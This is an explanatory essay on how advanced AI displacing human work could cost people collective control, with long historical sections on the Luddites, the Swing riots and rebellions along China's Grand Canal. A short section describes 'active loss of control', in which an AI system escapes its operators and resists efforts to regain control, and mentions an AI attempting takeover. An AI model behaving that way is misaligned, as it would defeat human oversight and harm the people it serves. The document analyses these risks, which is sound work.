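# Human displacement by advanced AI and the loss of collective control: how people have responded to being replaced by machines, and how they might respond again

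## How displacement could cost people control of their future

Displacement is the loss of a job, an income or a social role to a machine or a new way of organising work. Economists have studied it since the Industrial Revolution, mostly asking who loses wages or work, for how long, and what governments can do about it. Some researchers see a larger danger in artificial intelligence (AI), because it can take on professional work as well as routine tasks. If machines came to do most of what earns people money and respect, people in general might lose their say over the future, even without any machine seizing power.

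The argument has four steps. First, machines become able to do most work. Second, people lose their jobs or come to expect that they will. Third, they respond, whether by protesting, voting, bargaining or giving up. Fourth, their response, or their inability to respond effectively, leaves them with less say over their future than before. Any of these steps can fail to happen even if the earlier ones do. For instance, people might lose their jobs but keep their votes, and voting might be enough to preserve their say.

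In this argument, loss of control means a lasting inability of people in general to steer the economy, the state and the other institutions that decide their future. A recession or a bad government does not qualify. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as people having lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and having no realistic way to regain it. People could meet both conditions while remaining numerous and prosperous. Dependence on machines does not by itself meet either condition, because people often delegate decisions, for example to accountants and central banks, while keeping ways to change the rules or take the authority back.

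In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk* (2025), the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone argued that job losses and AI's threat to humanity's existence may be more closely linked than they seem. At a US Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal had reminded Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that Altman had called superhuman intelligence a threat to humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. People on Twitter mocked the senator for what sounded like a misunderstanding. Whittlestone's essay builds on *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues about the slow loss of human influence. In her version, AI does most cognitive tasks more efficiently than people, so the economic role of human work shrinks instead of shifting to new kinds of work. People with a small part in the economy have little power over it. AI systems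 control more and more of its resources, and eventually the economy may stop maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains that people need to survive.

The argument holds without so extreme an ending, because people who were well fed but had no influence over anything important would still have lost control. More usefully, Whittlestone suspects that those who worry about extreme risks from AI regard jobs as somebody else's subject.

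### Three routes to losing control

The simplest way people could lose control of their future is by losing bargaining power, which is what they can obtain because others need their work, taxes, military service or consent, or fear their revolt. If a city's bus drivers threaten to strike over their hours, the city has to negotiate as long as the buses need drivers. Once it can run the buses without them from the next morning, the drivers can still march and write letters, but nobody has to offer them anything. The argument is that the same could happen in nearly every trade. A rough measure of how far an economy depends on people's work is the labour share, the part of national income that pays for human work rather than going to owners of capital. Kulveit and colleagues report that it has stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century. The measure is rough because a few very highly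 paid specialists could keep the share high while everyone else lost their bargaining power.

People can also lose control by reacting to displacement in ways that damage the institutions that gave them a say. Imagine a town whose largest office employer replaces its staff with software. The residents elect a mayor who promises to punish those responsible and asks for unchecked power to do it. The mayor gets it, closes the local paper and rewrites the election rules. Four years later, many residents regret their vote but have no fair election in which to reverse it. At the scale of a country, this is the strongman problem. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred hope that anger over mass job losses would mobilise labour movements behind an international ban on advanced AI research, but they concede that the same losses might produce a fascist or authoritarian backlash instead.

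Felt displacement, the belief that one is or soon will be unnecessary, can be enough for this route, even if no one has lost a job. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, compares it to a bank run, in which depositors who wrongly believe their bank is failing withdraw their money and so make it fail. On this view, whom the public blames for a round of lay-offs matters more for politics than whether AI really caused it.

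The remaining route is voluntary handover, in which people give decisions or roles to machines by choice or habit. Doctors who read scans with the help of AI are an everyday example. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to find tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. It also describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. These results show how a handover could happen without anyone deciding on it, and how people could lose the ability to reverse it in the meantime. Neither result amounts to a loss of control, since a hospital can withdraw the software and retrain its staff.

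Some people would hand over control deliberately. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a conversation with someone building AI at a large laboratory who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. This person did not prefer that outcome, but saw no alternative once superintelligence arrived and feared extinction more. In the same month, Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that the heads of AI companies disagreed over whether people should willingly step aside. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, drew from his reply a distinction between letting machines govern people and letting them do more of people's work and analysis.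 The distinction is sound, but the doctor's case suggests how the second could gradually become the first, because much of governing is analysis and routine decisions.

These routes could open at different times. Workers' bargaining power collapses only when machines can replace most of them, but institutions can be damaged as soon as enough people believe this is coming, and people can hand over control once machines are good enough to be convenient. A forecast that employment will hold up for another decade is therefore reassuring about bargaining power, but much less so about the other two routes.

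### How this differs from a machine seizing power

Bengio and colleagues describe a passive loss of control, in which people come to rely so heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions that their own control weakens. They contrast this with active loss of control, the more familiar fear, in which a system escapes its operators and resists every attempt to regain control. Active loss of control requires a system that can undermine human oversight, tends to do so, and has been deployed where it has the opportunity.

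Displacement would mostly be a passive loss of control, since it could happen even if every machine did exactly what its owner asked. Making AI systems obedient, which is the aim of much technical safety research, would therefore not solve the problem, and the question would become whom the systems obey. There might also be no single moment when people could see that something had gone wrong. A firm that automates its accounts, a ministry that automates its case files and a voter who asks an assistant which party to support may each be acting sensibly, and any harm would come from the combined effect of such choices. A population that had already lost its leverage and skills would presumably also be less able to stop an AI system that did try to take over.

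### Why income support might not be enough

The usual answer to mass unemployment is to give people money, often through a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. This would deal with poverty, but Whittlestone objects that it would deal with nothing else, because giving people without jobs the money to live is different from giving them power in society. Workers can press for higher wages because somebody needs their work, while people who live on a payment get what the payer decides to give. If the payer is an elected government, recipients can still influence it with their votes. Whether they would keep that influence if the state no longer needed their work or their taxes is one of the main points in dispute.

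A person is obsolete when no one needs their work or judgment any more, even if others provide for them. This may harm people in ways that money cannot make up for. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Only about a quarter of those in work valued their jobs mainly for the pay, while a third valued the work for its own sake and the rest cared most about company or status. One worker in five would turn down a guaranteed income of up to 120% of their salary to stay in their job.

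Most, however, would leave their jobs if they were guaranteed their current salary. The offer was hypothetical, and a year without work might change some minds, but the answers suggest that many people would personally find income support a fair trade for their jobs. This complicates the argument about control, because people who accept the trade contentedly give up the same leverage as those who resent it. Jacobs also found that where workers expected AI to harm jobs in their industry, those attached to their work for reasons other than money showed the steepest rise in political pessimism and in the belief that the system is "rigged". The survey cannot show which of these attitudes causes the other, but it fits a pattern Jacobs takes from earlier research, in which welfare payments failed to keep workers displaced by technology from drifting towards populist parties.

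### What people might do about it

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways members can respond when a firm, club, country or other organisation declines. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and protest to change things, which he called voice. He also saw that complaints carry more weight when the person complaining could credibly leave. Displacement weakens both responses. Workers whose whole occupation is disappearing have no better employer to go to, and an employer who no longer needs them will not mind if they leave. They can still protest, but their only remaining leverage is the vote and the fear of disorder.

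People facing displacement have tried, or might try, at least the following:

- Machine breaking, as practised by the Luddites, English textile workers who attacked the new machinery in 1811 and 1812.
- Rebellion against the authorities that permit or protect the machines.
- Voting for extremist parties, which promise to restore what people have lost and treat courts, newspapers or minorities as obstacles.
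- Bans, either on a technology altogether or on its use in certain roles. Whittlestone suggests asking which jobs in politics, the economy and infrastructure people should keep for the sake of humanity's power as a whole, even where a machine would do them better.
- Bargaining for pay, retraining, a share of the profits, or a say in how employers use the technology.
- Resignation. Sterri and Skjelbred describe an "anticipatory helplessness" in which workers see no point in retraining for jobs that AI will have taken before they are ready.
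- Voluntary handover.

Most of these responses are forms of voice. Resignation fits Hirschman's scheme badly, since the resigned neither leave nor complain. It may be the response that matters most for control, because it meets no resistance and attracts no news coverage. Backlash is narrower than voice and means organised political demands for concrete measures against a technology or its owners. It differs from the unease people report to pollsters, which can be widespread in a country with very little backlash.

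Jedlička objects to the idea that people would slowly slide into powerlessness, arguing that such scenarios treat them as onlookers and leave out the conflict that disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked. He proposes the term "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development. His argument is a good reason to doubt any forecast in which nobody objects, but it does not show that objecting works, and he does not claim that it does. A revolt might halt the technology, or the authorities might suppress the revolt and gain power.

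### The disputed assumptions

People disagree most about whether AI will replace most work or only change it. Bengio and colleagues trace much of the disagreement among economists to two assumptions: whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, and whether new kinds of work will appear. History supports the optimists. Earlier machines caused serious hardship for the workers they displaced, but in the longer term real wages rose strongly for many workers. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, from November 2026, similarly argues that AI may take over many of the tasks within jobs without replacing the jobs themselves.

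The effect of automation on a job can depend on which tasks the machine takes over. When it takes over the expert tasks, more people can do what remains, so employment grows and pay falls. Satellite navigation did something like this to taxi driving, where knowing the streets had been the hard part. When a machine takes over the simple tasks, the job demands more skill, pays better and employs fewer people. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) builds a framework around such changes in the value of expertise, but its scenarios also include one in which human labour becomes obsolete.

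*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a paper from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that economists surveyed between October 2025 and February 2026 expected the share of Americans in the labour force to stay close to its historical trend up to 2030. They gave exceptionally rapid progress in AI a 14% chance. Although that probability is modest for a budget forecast, it is rather high for an event that might leave people without a place in the economy. The survey also predates most of what AI systems achieved in 2026, and 2030 is a short horizon for judging the long-term effects of displacement.

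A reader of Whittlestone's essay objected that nobody can automate "most human cognitive functions" because the list of them has no end. Reading was not on it 10,000 years ago, nor programming 500 years ago, and the reader expected people working with AI to do things no one can yet imagine. New tasks probably will appear. But people did the earlier ones because no machine could at the time, and machines can now read, write programs and drive cars. The objection holds only if people working with AI keep doing the new tasks better than AI alone.

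Even if AI changes jobs rather than eliminating them, workers can lose most of their say in how they do their work. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of how 33 parliaments deal with AI and work, points out that AI also alters supervision, monitoring, evaluation and authority in the workplace.

Pensioners also give reason to doubt that people need to work to have political power. They do no paid work, yet politicians in many democracies court them eagerly. Perhaps a whole population could keep its influence in the same way. But pensioners live among workers who fund the state through taxes and expect to grow old themselves, and nobody has yet seen whether pensioners would keep their influence if no one worked.

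The speed of displacement also matters, and both fast and slow change carry risks. Whittlestone's reader feared rapid change because it leaves people little time to adapt. Sterri and Skjelbred see a greater risk of inaction when change is slow, because a sudden shock gives workers a common grievance, whereas people who lose their jobs a few at a time may each conclude that they failed to keep up.

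## Machine breaking in England, 1811 to 1832

Between 1811 and 1832, English workers responded to new machinery with three waves of organised violence. Textile workers who called themselves followers of Ned Ludd smashed knitting and shearing frames from 1811, handloom weavers in Lancashire destroyed power looms in 1826, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines from 1830. In each case the machines threatened many people in one trade and district at once, which gave them a common grievance. Almost none of them could vote, so their experience shows what displaced workers could get without the vote.

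### What the Luddites wanted

The Luddites were skilled workers, many of whom used machines every day, although "Luddite" now means somebody who dislikes technology. *Writings of the Luddites* (Binfield, 2004) describes them as artisans who wrecked machines to protect their wages, their jobs and the reputation of their trades. Their leader, Ned Ludd, was imaginary. *'Engines of Mischief'* (Randall, 2006) retells the story that he was a knitter's apprentice who, when told to "square his needles", flattened the workings of his frame with a hammer.

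The movement began among the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire, who made stockings in their villages for merchants called hosiers. Most knitters rented their frames and earned a rate for each piece. They attacked the wide frame, which produced a flat sheet of knitted cloth that somebody with little training could cut up and sew into cheap stockings. Knitters had long accepted the wide frame for making pantaloons, but they objected to hosiers who used it for shoddy stockings, cut the piece rates and hired "colts", workers who had not served the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required.

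In Yorkshire the machine itself was more clearly the problem. Croppers there trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds, and the shearing frame did the same job but required much less skill. Around Manchester, weavers attacked factories that used steam looms, often during food riots.

Breaking frames was also a way of bargaining. The knitters lived in scattered villages, which made strikes hard to organise but left the hosiers' property exposed. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called the tactic "collective bargaining by riot". Early in 1811, knitters at Arnold, near Nottingham, removed the jack-wires from the frames they objected to, which stopped the machines without lasting damage. The hosiers would not compromise. On 11 March, after a demonstration in Nottingham, a crowd at Arnold broke fifty frames, and more attacks followed. On 26 March the hosiers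 held a public meeting, condemned the violence and recommended that the trade pay the "old prices" for properly made stockings.

The knitters had won this concession within about two weeks, and by Randall's account the agreement seems to have lasted through the summer. They had no way to make it last longer, and it broke down in the autumn, when trade worsened and more hosiers turned to wide frames. The attacks resumed in November. Further negotiations in December, some of them through the Nottingham newspapers, failed.

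Britain's wartime trade restrictions, the Orders in Council, had led the United States to close its ports to British ships, and the harvests of 1810 and 1811 were poor. Binfield considers the lost markets and expensive food greater threats to textile workers than machinery, which was easier to attack.

### Appeals to Parliament

The workers had tried legal remedies for decades. In 1778 the framework knitters petitioned Parliament to regulate their trade, and rioted when it refused. The croppers could cite a law from the reign of Edward VI against the gig mill, a machine that prepared cloth for shearing. In January 1812 the knitters opened a declaration by claiming that a charter from Charles II empowered them to destroy frames that made fraudulent goods (Marxists Internet Archive, *A Luddite Manifesto in Nottinghamshire, 1812*). The National Archives' *Record revealed* recounts that Luddites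 also drew up petitions, held public protests and wrote to officials.

Cotton weavers asked for a minimum wage, and in May 1808 George Rose brought a bill to the House of Commons on their behalf. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he told members that both the masters and the men consented to it. Parliament rejected the bill. When weavers petitioned again in 1809, Hansard reports that the MP Davies Giddy called fixing the price of labour by law "the most ruinous principle which could be adopted in any country". *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, points out that the weavers' position was conservative, since they wanted the authorities to enforce existing laws. Parliament repealed the relevant wage clauses in 1813.

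The framework knitters also failed to get their trade regulated. Their organiser, Gravenor Henson, and a committee of knitters lobbied for a bill for more than five months. The Lords rejected it in a single afternoon, on 24 July 1812, after the Earl of Lauderdale objected to any interference in bargains between masters and workmen (Luddite Bicentenary, *The Framework-knitters Bill is rejected by the House of Lords*, 2012).

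Even a settlement that most employers accepted, as the masters did in 1808, needed a law to enforce it, because an employer who paid a decent rate risked losing business to one who did not. Parliament refused to legislate, which made such settlements very hard to keep.

### How the state responded

The UK Parliament's *Frame Breaking Act* of March 1812 made it a capital crime to destroy a stocking frame, or to break into a building intending to do so. The previous maximum penalty was fourteen years' transportation, which meant shipping the convict to a penal colony. Lord Byron opposed the bill in his first speech in the House of Lords. In a protest printed in Hansard, dissenting peers complained that even the bill's supporters had described it as "indiscriminately inflicting the punishment of death".

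Courts hanged about 60 to 70 Luddites while the Act was in force, although judges seem to have relied on older laws. A Nottingham court sentenced seven Luddites to transportation in March 1812, according to The Victorian Web. The government deployed about 12,000 troops, more than the Duke of Wellington had taken to Portugal in 1808. Magistrates also hired spies, and a speaker in Parliament alleged that ten people at a meeting near Manchester were spies who had incited the rest.

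In Yorkshire the attacks became deadlier and then stopped. Luddites failed to take Rawfolds Mill in April 1812, and a group led by George Mellor murdered the mill owner William Horsfall. The government tried more than 60 men at York in January 1813. The court acquitted 30 and sentenced others, including Mellor, to hang. Juries at Lancaster had already acquitted dozens of accused Luddites, and the Crown offered pardons to those who swore loyalty.

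Repression only partly explains why Luddism faded. Binfield also credits the withdrawal of the Orders in Council, cheaper food, and some concessions on wages and on how employers used the machines. The Luddites therefore won a little, though it is not clear from the evidence how much they won by violence and how much better trade would have brought anyway.

### The power-loom riots of 1826

The earnings of Lancashire's handloom weavers fell much further than those of the knitters. A weaver could expect six shillings a day in 1792. By 1826 weavers earned less than that in a week, for sixteen-hour days, and a quarter of the weavers in Bolton had no work. Over three days in April 1826, crowds attacked 21 mills and destroyed more than 1,000 power looms. Soldiers shot six people dead at Chatterton, and special constables arrested about 20 ringleaders at night.

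Some manufacturers then agreed to pay a standard rate, which they admitted was a starvation wage, but others undercut them. Those who kept to the agreement asked William Huskisson, the minister responsible for trade, for a legal minimum wage, and he refused. As in Nottingham in 1811, violence had made employers agree to terms that nobody would enforce. When petitioners raised the question of a legal minimum again in 1828, an MP reminded them, according to Hansard, that Commons committees had found a minimum wage "inadmissible in principle".

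### The Swing riots

Threshing means beating grain loose from its husks. Farm labourers did it by hand through the winter, when there was little other work, and it provided up to half of their income for the season. A horse-driven threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-driven one about ten times. The machines spread quickly after 1810 as they became cheaper and more reliable.

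In August 1830, labourers in Kent began to riot. The unrest became known as the Swing riots, after the fictitious "Captain Swing" in whose name farmers were sent threatening letters. It spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine breaking and attacks on the authorities. In the second half of 1830 alone, rioters attacked 514 threshing machines.

The rioters attacked machines, but machines may not have caused the riots. The harvest had been poor, enclosure had turned common land into private fields, and many labourers resented how parishes ran poor relief. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and his colleagues argued in 2015 that scholars had greatly exaggerated fear of machinery as a cause of the Luddite and Swing riots. Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested this in *Rage against the Machines* by comparing 9,674 parishes in England and Wales.

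Nobody counted threshing machines at the time, so "Rage Against the Machines" locates them using advertisements in 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830. Advertisements for farms for sale or lease usually listed the equipment, and manufacturers sometimes named their customers. The search found 549 advertisements from 466 parishes that mentioned a threshing machine, and the paper adds machines from official surveys of agriculture. The probability of a riot was 13.6% in parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes with one.

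They then used regression, a statistical method, to compare parishes while allowing for differences in population density, the share of farm workers, distance from the first riots and other factors. Each additional recorded machine was associated with about 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, a large difference given that the average parish had only 0.31 riots.

### What the soil can tell us

A comparison of this kind can mislead. Farmers who feared riots might have avoided buying machines, which would hide part of the effect, or some unmeasured grievance might have been common in just the places where machines were. Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for an instrument, meaning something that affected how many machines a parish had but had no other influence on whether people rioted. They chose heavy clay soil, and the reasoning runs as follows:

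1. Early machines could thresh only wheat at a profit. British clay was hard to work, so farmers preferred to grow wheat on lighter soil.
2. Parishes on heavy soil should therefore have had fewer machines. A parish entirely on heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines than a parish with none, after allowing for other differences. That is a big gap, because the average was only 0.062.
3. Parishes on heavy soil also had fewer riots, by 0.218 per parish.
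4. If soil affected riots only through machines, then 0.034 machines account for 0.218 riots. Dividing the second number by the first gives about 6.4 riots per machine.

This is about seventeen times the plain regression's estimate. Caprettini and Voth attribute the difference mainly to farmers' fear of riots and to missing data. Newspapers mentioned only a fraction of the machines in use. Of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines, only 36 had a published advertisement for one. Many parishes counted as having no machines therefore had them, so the plain regression understates how much machines mattered.

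But the unrecorded machines also inflate the larger estimate, because the gap of 0.034 counts only recorded machines. If only about one machine in nine was recorded, as the attacked parishes suggest, the real gap was nearer 0.3, and the effect of each machine was about 0.7 riots. This calculation is rough because parishes with attacks may not have been typical, but it brings the two estimates much closer together.

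Another reason not to take the estimate of 6.4 riots per machine literally is that, multiplied by the average number of recorded machines, it implies about 0.4 machine-caused riots per parish, more than the 0.31 riots of all kinds that took place. The margin of error runs from roughly 3 to 9.5 riots per machine, and the lower part of that range is consistent with the actual number of riots. The study is much better evidence that machines caused riots than of how many they caused.

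Even that conclusion depends on soil affecting unrest only through the use of machines. Wheat districts might have suffered more from a bad wheat harvest, for example, or had more labourers without other winter work. Caprettini and Voth allowed for how well each parish suited cereals in general, and found that heavy soil did not predict spending on poor relief, the mix of occupations or riots before 1830. The result for earlier riots is reassuring, but the test is weak because they found only 679 incidents in the seven decades before Swing. In an earlier summary of the research, *Rage against the machines* (2018), they instead used suitability for wheat and the availability of water power to predict where farmers would install machines, and again found more unrest where conditions favoured the machines.

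This evidence makes Mokyr's doubts look too strong, at least for 1830, but machines were still one cause among several. In the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), Voth compared the riots to a wildfire, saying that someone will always throw a match and the question is why the forest was dry.

### Where machines caused less trouble

Labourers who could find other work rioted less. Caprettini and Voth split the parishes by their distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres. The association between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the closer half as in the more distant half. Labourers near a growing town could look for a job there and, in Hirschman's terms, people who could leave had less need to protest.

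Machines were associated with markedly more unrest where landowners had enclosed more land. Labourers had often kept a cow or some sheep on common land, and those who lost that land to enclosure depended entirely on wages. According to the 2018 summary, the link between machines and riots was weaker in parishes with more generous poor relief.

These comparisons are less secure than the main result. The soil instrument was too weak to use on half the parishes at a time, so the comparisons rely on the plain regression, and Caprettini and Voth call them suggestive. But they are consistent with each other, and how people reacted to losing their winter work seems to have depended a good deal on what else they had to live on.

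### What the rioters gained

Army units put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, most of which the authorities commuted.

The rioters may have had more success against the machines. *Rage Against the Machines*, a working paper by Caprettini and Voth (2017), reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in areas where riots had broken out. According to the 2018 summary, farmers in those areas avoided other kinds of new machines too. If this is right, the violence gave labourers more time before machines replaced them, but did some harm to the local economy. The finding deserves some caution, because Caprettini and Voth left it out of the abstract of the published 2020 article, and areas that rioted may have differed from their neighbours in other ways that held back investment.

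The riots may also have changed the constitution. In 1830 at most 3% of the English population could vote. Large industrial cities such as Manchester had no members of Parliament, while nearly deserted villages had two. The Whig party wanted limited reform, and the Tories opposed it. In March 1831 the Whigs' reform bill passed a crucial vote in the Commons by 302 to 301, and the general election that followed was in effect a referendum on it.

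Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, asked whether voters who had seen riots nearby were more likely to elect reformers. They counted the Swing riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies and compared the results of the 1831 election with earlier ones. Each additional riot raised the share of seats won by reformers by 0.47 percentage points. They estimate that the riots raised the reformers' average share from 42.9% to 48.1%, while the actual share rose to 56.6%. They call this about half of the increase, but it is closer to two-fifths. Their other methods gave effects two to five times as large. As a check, they tested whether the location of the later riots predicted the results of the 1830 election, held before most of the riots, and it did not.

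This fits the theory that elites share power when they fear revolution. Lord Grey, the prime minister who carried the reform, said his principle was "reforming to preserve, and not to overthrow". But *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, a later paper by the same two economists, Aidt and Franck, examined how members of Parliament voted in March 1831. It found that violence in towns had some influence on members, rural violence had none, and petitions and peaceful agitation mattered more than either. The two results are compatible because most members did not live in the constituencies they represented, whereas the voters of a market town could see the haystacks burning. Together they suggest that the Swing riots helped reform by influencing voters in the election rather than by frightening Parliament directly, and that peaceful campaigning also helped a great deal.

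*The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* (Cox, Fresh and Saiegh, 2023) gives a less flattering account of what the elite wanted. It argues that the Whigs were mainly trying to limit the Crown's power, and that doing so made taxpayers willing to fund professional police forces, which they had long feared as a tool of royal tyranny. Towns began setting up such forces within a few years. In 81 boroughs that did so in 1836, the police soon took up 23% of spending. On this view, riots gave property owners a reason to support reform because it would lead to better-funded protection against rioters.

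The riots helped to widen political power, but the labourers themselves did not get the vote. The Reform Act of 1832 enlarged the electorate from 2–3% of the population to 4–6%, mostly by admitting middle-class men with enough property. Two years later the new Parliament rewrote the poor laws, a change that Aidt and Franck list among the policies that favoured the existing elite.

### The long wait for higher wages

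Industrialisation took a long time to bring higher wages. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, calculated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. He named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s, just as the period was ending.

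In Allen's explanation, the new technology needed a great deal of capital, such as machines and factories. Capital was scarce, so the rate of profit doubled. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to around half by the middle of the nineteenth. Capitalists invested much of their profits, and once there was enough capital for the new technology, wages rose along with output. On this account, the inequality was part of how growth worked, and it ended without anyone planning it.

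Other economic historians dispute the numbers. Gregory Clark estimates that real wages rose by 46.5% between 1780 and 1840, and Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf put the rise at 35%. Allen had found Clark's earlier figures unconvincing. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, accepts Allen's wage series but not his conclusion about who got the gains. Using corrected data, Crafts finds that output per worker rose by about 38% over the period and real wages by 18%, a smaller gap than Allen found.

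Crafts also argues that Allen used the wrong prices to calculate the labour share. Food was expensive and factory-made cloth was getting cheaper, so a wage that bought little more bread could still be a steady share of the value of national output. Measured against the prices of all British output, wages kept up with productivity after 1800, and the labour share rose slightly, from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860. Allen had anticipated part of this objection. He calculated the share at current prices and found that it still fell, from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. But Crafts had better estimates of national income, so the claim that machines shifted income from workers to capitalists on a large scale now looks doubtful.

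The two accounts differ less for people who lived on wages. Even in Crafts's figures, real wages rose by less than 12% from 1770 to 1820. He blames slow productivity growth and a fast-growing population, and considers the result good by the standards of earlier centuries. Averages also obscure the losses of people whose trades the machines destroyed. A handloom weaver who lost his living in 1826 gained nothing from the higher wages that factory workers earned in 1860, and had most likely died by then.

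### What the displaced still had

The machines of this period took over particular tasks, and employers still needed people for the rest. Wide frames needed knitters to work them, so the hosiers had to agree on prices with the knitters. Threshing machines raised unemployment in winter but had no measurable effect on it in summer, when farmers needed the same labourers in the fields. The growing towns needed workers too. In Allen's account, this continuing need for labour eventually ended the pause, because more capital was of little use without more people to work with it.

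Displaced workers could also frighten the elite, often more than they intended. The Swing rioters had no organised political programme, yet in February 1831 a London newspaper printed a letter describing Captain Swing as a statesman "of the first class" who meant to bring in universal suffrage. The elite remembered the French Revolution of 1789 and had just seen another in July 1830. They did not know how far English labourers would go, or whether the industrial workers of the north would join them.

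The authorities also needed people to put down a revolt, and could not fully rely on the soldiers they sent. On the first day of the power-loom riots, mounted soldiers with drawn swords met a crowd of weavers on the road and ordered them to disperse. Some of the older weavers asked whether they were supposed to starve. The soldiers gave the crowd the sandwiches from their haversacks and left, and the weavers went on to break the looms.

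## Rebellion in China, resignation in Austria and extremist votes in Germany, 1826 to 1933

Many of the English machine breakers still had some work and were fighting to keep it. Boatmen on China's Grand Canal, mill workers in the Austrian village of Marienthal and millions of Germans in the slump of the early 1930s lost much more. Some people along the canal rebelled, most people in Marienthal gave up, and many German voters turned to parties that wanted to abolish the republic.

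The Chinese government moved its grain shipments from the canal to the sea, and the Austrians and Germans lost their work in an economic slump, so none of these is a pure case of machines replacing people. The Chinese case comes closest to what people fear from AI, because the new route needed less labour and the old jobs did not come back.

### The end of the Grand Canal

The Grand Canal runs 1,776 kilometres from Hangzhou to Beijing. The Qing dynasty used it to supply the capital with tribute grain, a tax that people in the south paid in rice. In the early nineteenth century the boats delivered about 560 million pounds of rice a year, and the government let them carry some 200 million pounds of other goods free of duty. The traffic gave work to sailors, dockworkers, boatbuilders and repair crews, and to the inns and shops that served them.

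In 1825 floods broke the canal where it met the Yellow River. The government tried sending the grain by sea in 1826, which proved faster and cheaper. Groups with a stake in the canal resisted, and the boats returned to it the following year. In the late 1840s the government began switching permanently to the sea route. Shipments by canal ended after 1855, maintenance stopped, and long stretches silted up. Linqing, a trading city on the canal, had more than 200,000 people in the late eighteenth century, but by the early twentieth its population was below 50,000.

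Opponents of the sea route had warned that it would cause disorder. *Rebel on the Canal* (Cao and Chen, 2022) tested this warning. It used the official chronicle of the Qing court to count 1,144 outbreaks of rebellion between 1650 and 1911 in 575 counties, 73 of which lay on the canal. The count excluded the movements of existing rebel armies.

The study's method, difference-in-differences, measures how much rebellion increased in the canal counties after 1826 and subtracts the increase in the other counties. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected the whole region equally, such as a weakening dynasty. Comparing each county with its own past removes the effect of lasting differences between counties, such as hilly terrain.

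After 1826, the yearly number of rebellions per million people (using population estimates for 1600) rose by about 0.039 more in canal counties than elsewhere. That is one extra rebellion about every 26 years for a million people living along the canal. The extra rise equalled 117% of the average for all counties over the whole period, which was 0.033. The American Economic Association's *China's Grand Canal* (2022), a summary for general readers, instead compares canal counties directly with regions without direct access, and reports more than twice as much rebellion in the canal counties.

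### Did losing the canal cause the rebellions?

Several checks make it less likely that the canal counties became restless for some other reason. Before 1826, rebellion followed the same trend in the canal counties and the comparison counties. Afterwards, the extra rebellions occurred only north of the Yellow River, where the canal became almost unnavigable. South of the river, boats still carried rice towards Shanghai for the sea voyage, and the canal counties were no more rebellious than their neighbours. Cao and Chen also found no comparable rise in rebellion along the Yangtze, the Yellow River, the coast or the roads used by government couriers. The estimated effect was larger when they excluded the areas caught up in the Taiping Rebellion, the civil war of 1851 to 1864.

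The choice of 1826 as the starting date is harder to defend. Brunet, in *Shuo Chen & Yiming Cao*, quotes the Yale historian Taisu Zhang, who thought the basic conclusion was probably correct but asked why an experiment that lasted one year should have unsettled the region for decades. Cao and Chen reply that the experiment made the canal's closure foreseeable and that traffic declined from then on. Their evidence for the decline is weak. The shipping records are sparse, and the customs figures that show a 30% fall in trade run from 1818 to 1831, so part of the fall may have come before the experiment.

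If the canal did not really decline until the 1840s, something else must explain the extra rebellions of 1826 to 1835, and it might explain some of the later ones too. But the gap between the two groups of counties narrowed between 1836 and 1845, when canal traffic seems to have recovered, and widened again once the government moved towards closing the route. An unrelated grievance would be unlikely to follow the traffic so closely.

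Cao and Chen have made their data and code public, and Sorbonne DevEcon's *Rebel on the Canal* takes students through the main model. Nobody appears to have published a formal comment on the study or an independent replication.

### From boat crews to gangs

The court chronicle gives the time and place of each rebellion, but the study has no data on individual rebels' occupations, so Cao and Chen have to infer them. Grain prices did not rise measurably when the canal declined, and the decline's effect on rebellion was no stronger in good farming country, so farmers and hungry consumers were probably not the main rebels. The effect was weaker in counties that also lay on a courier road, which offered another route for trade. It also seems to have been weaker near the Yangtze, where boatmen could look for similar work, although the estimates are too imprecise to be sure. Labourers near manufacturing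 towns had also rioted less during the Swing riots.

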